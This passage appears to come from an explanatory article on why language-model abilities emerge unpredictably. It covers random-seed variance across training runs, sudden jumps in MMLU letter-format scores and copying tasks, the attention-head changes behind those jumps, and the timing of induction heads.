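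As expected from its size, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored around 25% or higher in every run with 10% MMLU data. Zhao and colleagues describe the same two peaks for this model at much lower shares of MMLU data. An earlier version of their paper, based on 20 seeds, described this model's transition as more continuous, because some runs gave a letter on some questions and not on others. If so, f can take values between 0 and 1, and a run does not have to learn the format all at once.

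### How close this is to ordinary pretraining

A reset model has already completed most of its training, and its lower layers retain what they learned from trillions of tokens. Those layers are identical in all 80 runs, whereas the seed of an ordinary run affects every layer. Even at 5%, the new training data also contained far more exam questions than ordinary web text does.

The reset may not have removed the most important mechanism, the heads that find the correct letter. In Chinchilla and Olmo, some of these heads are in earlier layers than the last, so some of Qwen's may have survived. But Qwen's new output layer had to relearn which internal state stands for which token, including the letters A to D. Some of the format failures may therefore reflect a model that was relearning how to write anything, a problem that no base model has at the end of pretraining. Zhao and colleagues say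 that others should check their finding by pretraining models from scratch with different seeds.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

| MMLU format | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs |
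|---|---|---|
| Letter | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| Cloze | 37.5% | 0.1 points |

The scores show no sign of two peaks in either format. The letter scores vary only slightly more than random guessing would, which has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a test of this length. But the runs probably stopped too early to settle the question. OLMo, which is about the same size as these models, began to improve in letter format at about 400 billion tokens. In Madaan and colleagues' own single run with 13 billion parameters, the letter score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, and so did the probability of the correct choice. One run can't show whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point, at a different point or not at all. Continuing the ten smaller runs to 500 billion tokens might have shown whether the timing varies between seeds. If the models had learned the letter format at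 different times, a test in the middle of that period would have found two peaks.

Different seeds usually give similar results on whole benchmarks. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) nine times each, changing both the initial weights and the order of the training text. With the originals, this made ten runs per size. On the four tests where all sizes did better than chance, only two of the fifty runs stood out from the others of their size, and the training loss had spiked in both.

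But runs with similar totals may not have the same abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues compared different runs' answers on two sets of science questions and found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means the answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they agree completely. Some of this disagreement must be noise on questions where two options were almost equally probable. Some could also come from runs learning different skills, whose effects would largely cancel out in the totals.

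### What changes inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such skills in ten runs of each of the same five Pythia sizes. The tasks were very simple, and most had a single prompt. In the copying task, the prompt gives a string of numbers, then repeats it without the last one, which the model has to supply. For each run, they looked for the first saved checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

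All twenty runs of the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although runs of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

This metric is continuous, so the leap does not come from a right-or-wrong scoring rule. The leap may still have been less sharp than it looks. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, and a steady rise between two of them would look like a leap. A hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% is also nearly invisible on a graph of probability. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings on the same model, it learned to complete them at different times, so an average over many strings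 would rise more gradually.

They traced the leap to changes in attention. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and the full set of these weights is its attention pattern. The researchers recorded the patterns in the first checkpoint that got the answer right. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same prompt and replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated this for each head, selected the 16 heads whose replacement patterns raised the probability of the correct token most, and inserted all 16 patterns together.

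The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the missing performance. Inserting fewer patterns helped less, so the ability depended on several heads. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to specific tokens. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, and the task required both heads.

Three other tasks gave similar results:

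- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- finishing a sentence such as "When Ana and Ben went out, Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ana".

On a sentence of the last kind, one head put much of its attention on the wrong name, then switched to the right one when the ability appeared.

This is better evidence of a cause than the patterns and the ability appearing together. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already pass on a token once its heads attended to the right one, but they didn't yet do that on their own. In a copying task, though, an attention pattern that points to the right token nearly supplies the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

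Their comparison of different strings partly addresses the second concern. In seven runs of the largest model, they found the 16 most important heads for each of several strings. On average, two strings shared 23% of the heads on their combined lists, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random. In one of the seven runs, the overlap was barely above chance.

### Why the right pattern takes so long to find

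Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks where they knew the correct one. In the first task, a network reads 16 bits and has to output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits (whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even), as in the experiment Barak described.

The total loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another output bit. At the drop the researchers examined most closely, two heads concentrated their attention on the three relevant input bits at the same moment. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right bits from the start, the loss fell smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help and finished in under 1,000 with it, so the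 arithmetic was evidently easy once the network had found the right inputs.

The second task used longer inputs and a simple rule in which each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As the rows got longer, the loss stayed flat for longer, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the right pattern built in, the loss stayed flat for about 100 steps at every length.

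Models learned both tasks more easily when they had more attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will do so early. That would explain why larger Pythia models learned the copying task sooner and more often, and why their results depended less on chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar effect of model size on ordinary text. Early in training, the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds became more alike, then sharply less alike. Only the larger models later grew more alike again.

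All these Pythia models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and most of the tasks require little more than finding a token and repeating it. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. They could plausibly extend to naming the letter of a multiple-choice answer, because the model also has to look up a token earlier in the prompt. Abilities that depend on many facts are less likely to require a few attention patterns to form first. The patterns in the artificial tasks also depended only on position, whereas a head that finds an earlier occurrence of a word has to respond to content.

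### How random the timing is

Not every ability arrives at an unpredictable time. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers trained models with three seeds in each of six set-ups and recorded when induction heads formed. The timing typically varied by only 2% to 16% between seeds. It depended far more on the amount of text per training step (the batch size) and on the length of each passage (the context). With B passages per batch and C tokens per passage, the number of steps was roughly

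steps = e^13.5 · B^(−0.47) · C^(−0.59)

Induction heads took about 20,000 steps to form when each batch had 16 passages of 64 tokens, and about 800 steps when each had 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. The Pythia models all had the same batch size and context length, and van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed, which is about when induction heads usually form. The models learned to copy a whole string later, and the timing varied much more.

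For the less regular abilities, a model's overall loss is not enough to predict whether it will succeed. Two Pythia runs of the same size probably finish with nearly the same loss, yet one may copy the string and the other not, so a loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues proposed could at best give the odds. A forecaster could estimate those odds by training small models many times at several sizes, measuring the share that succeed at each size, and extending the trend. This takes more runs than most researchers can afford. If 5% of runs acquire an ability, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will. The developer of a very large model usually trains it only once.
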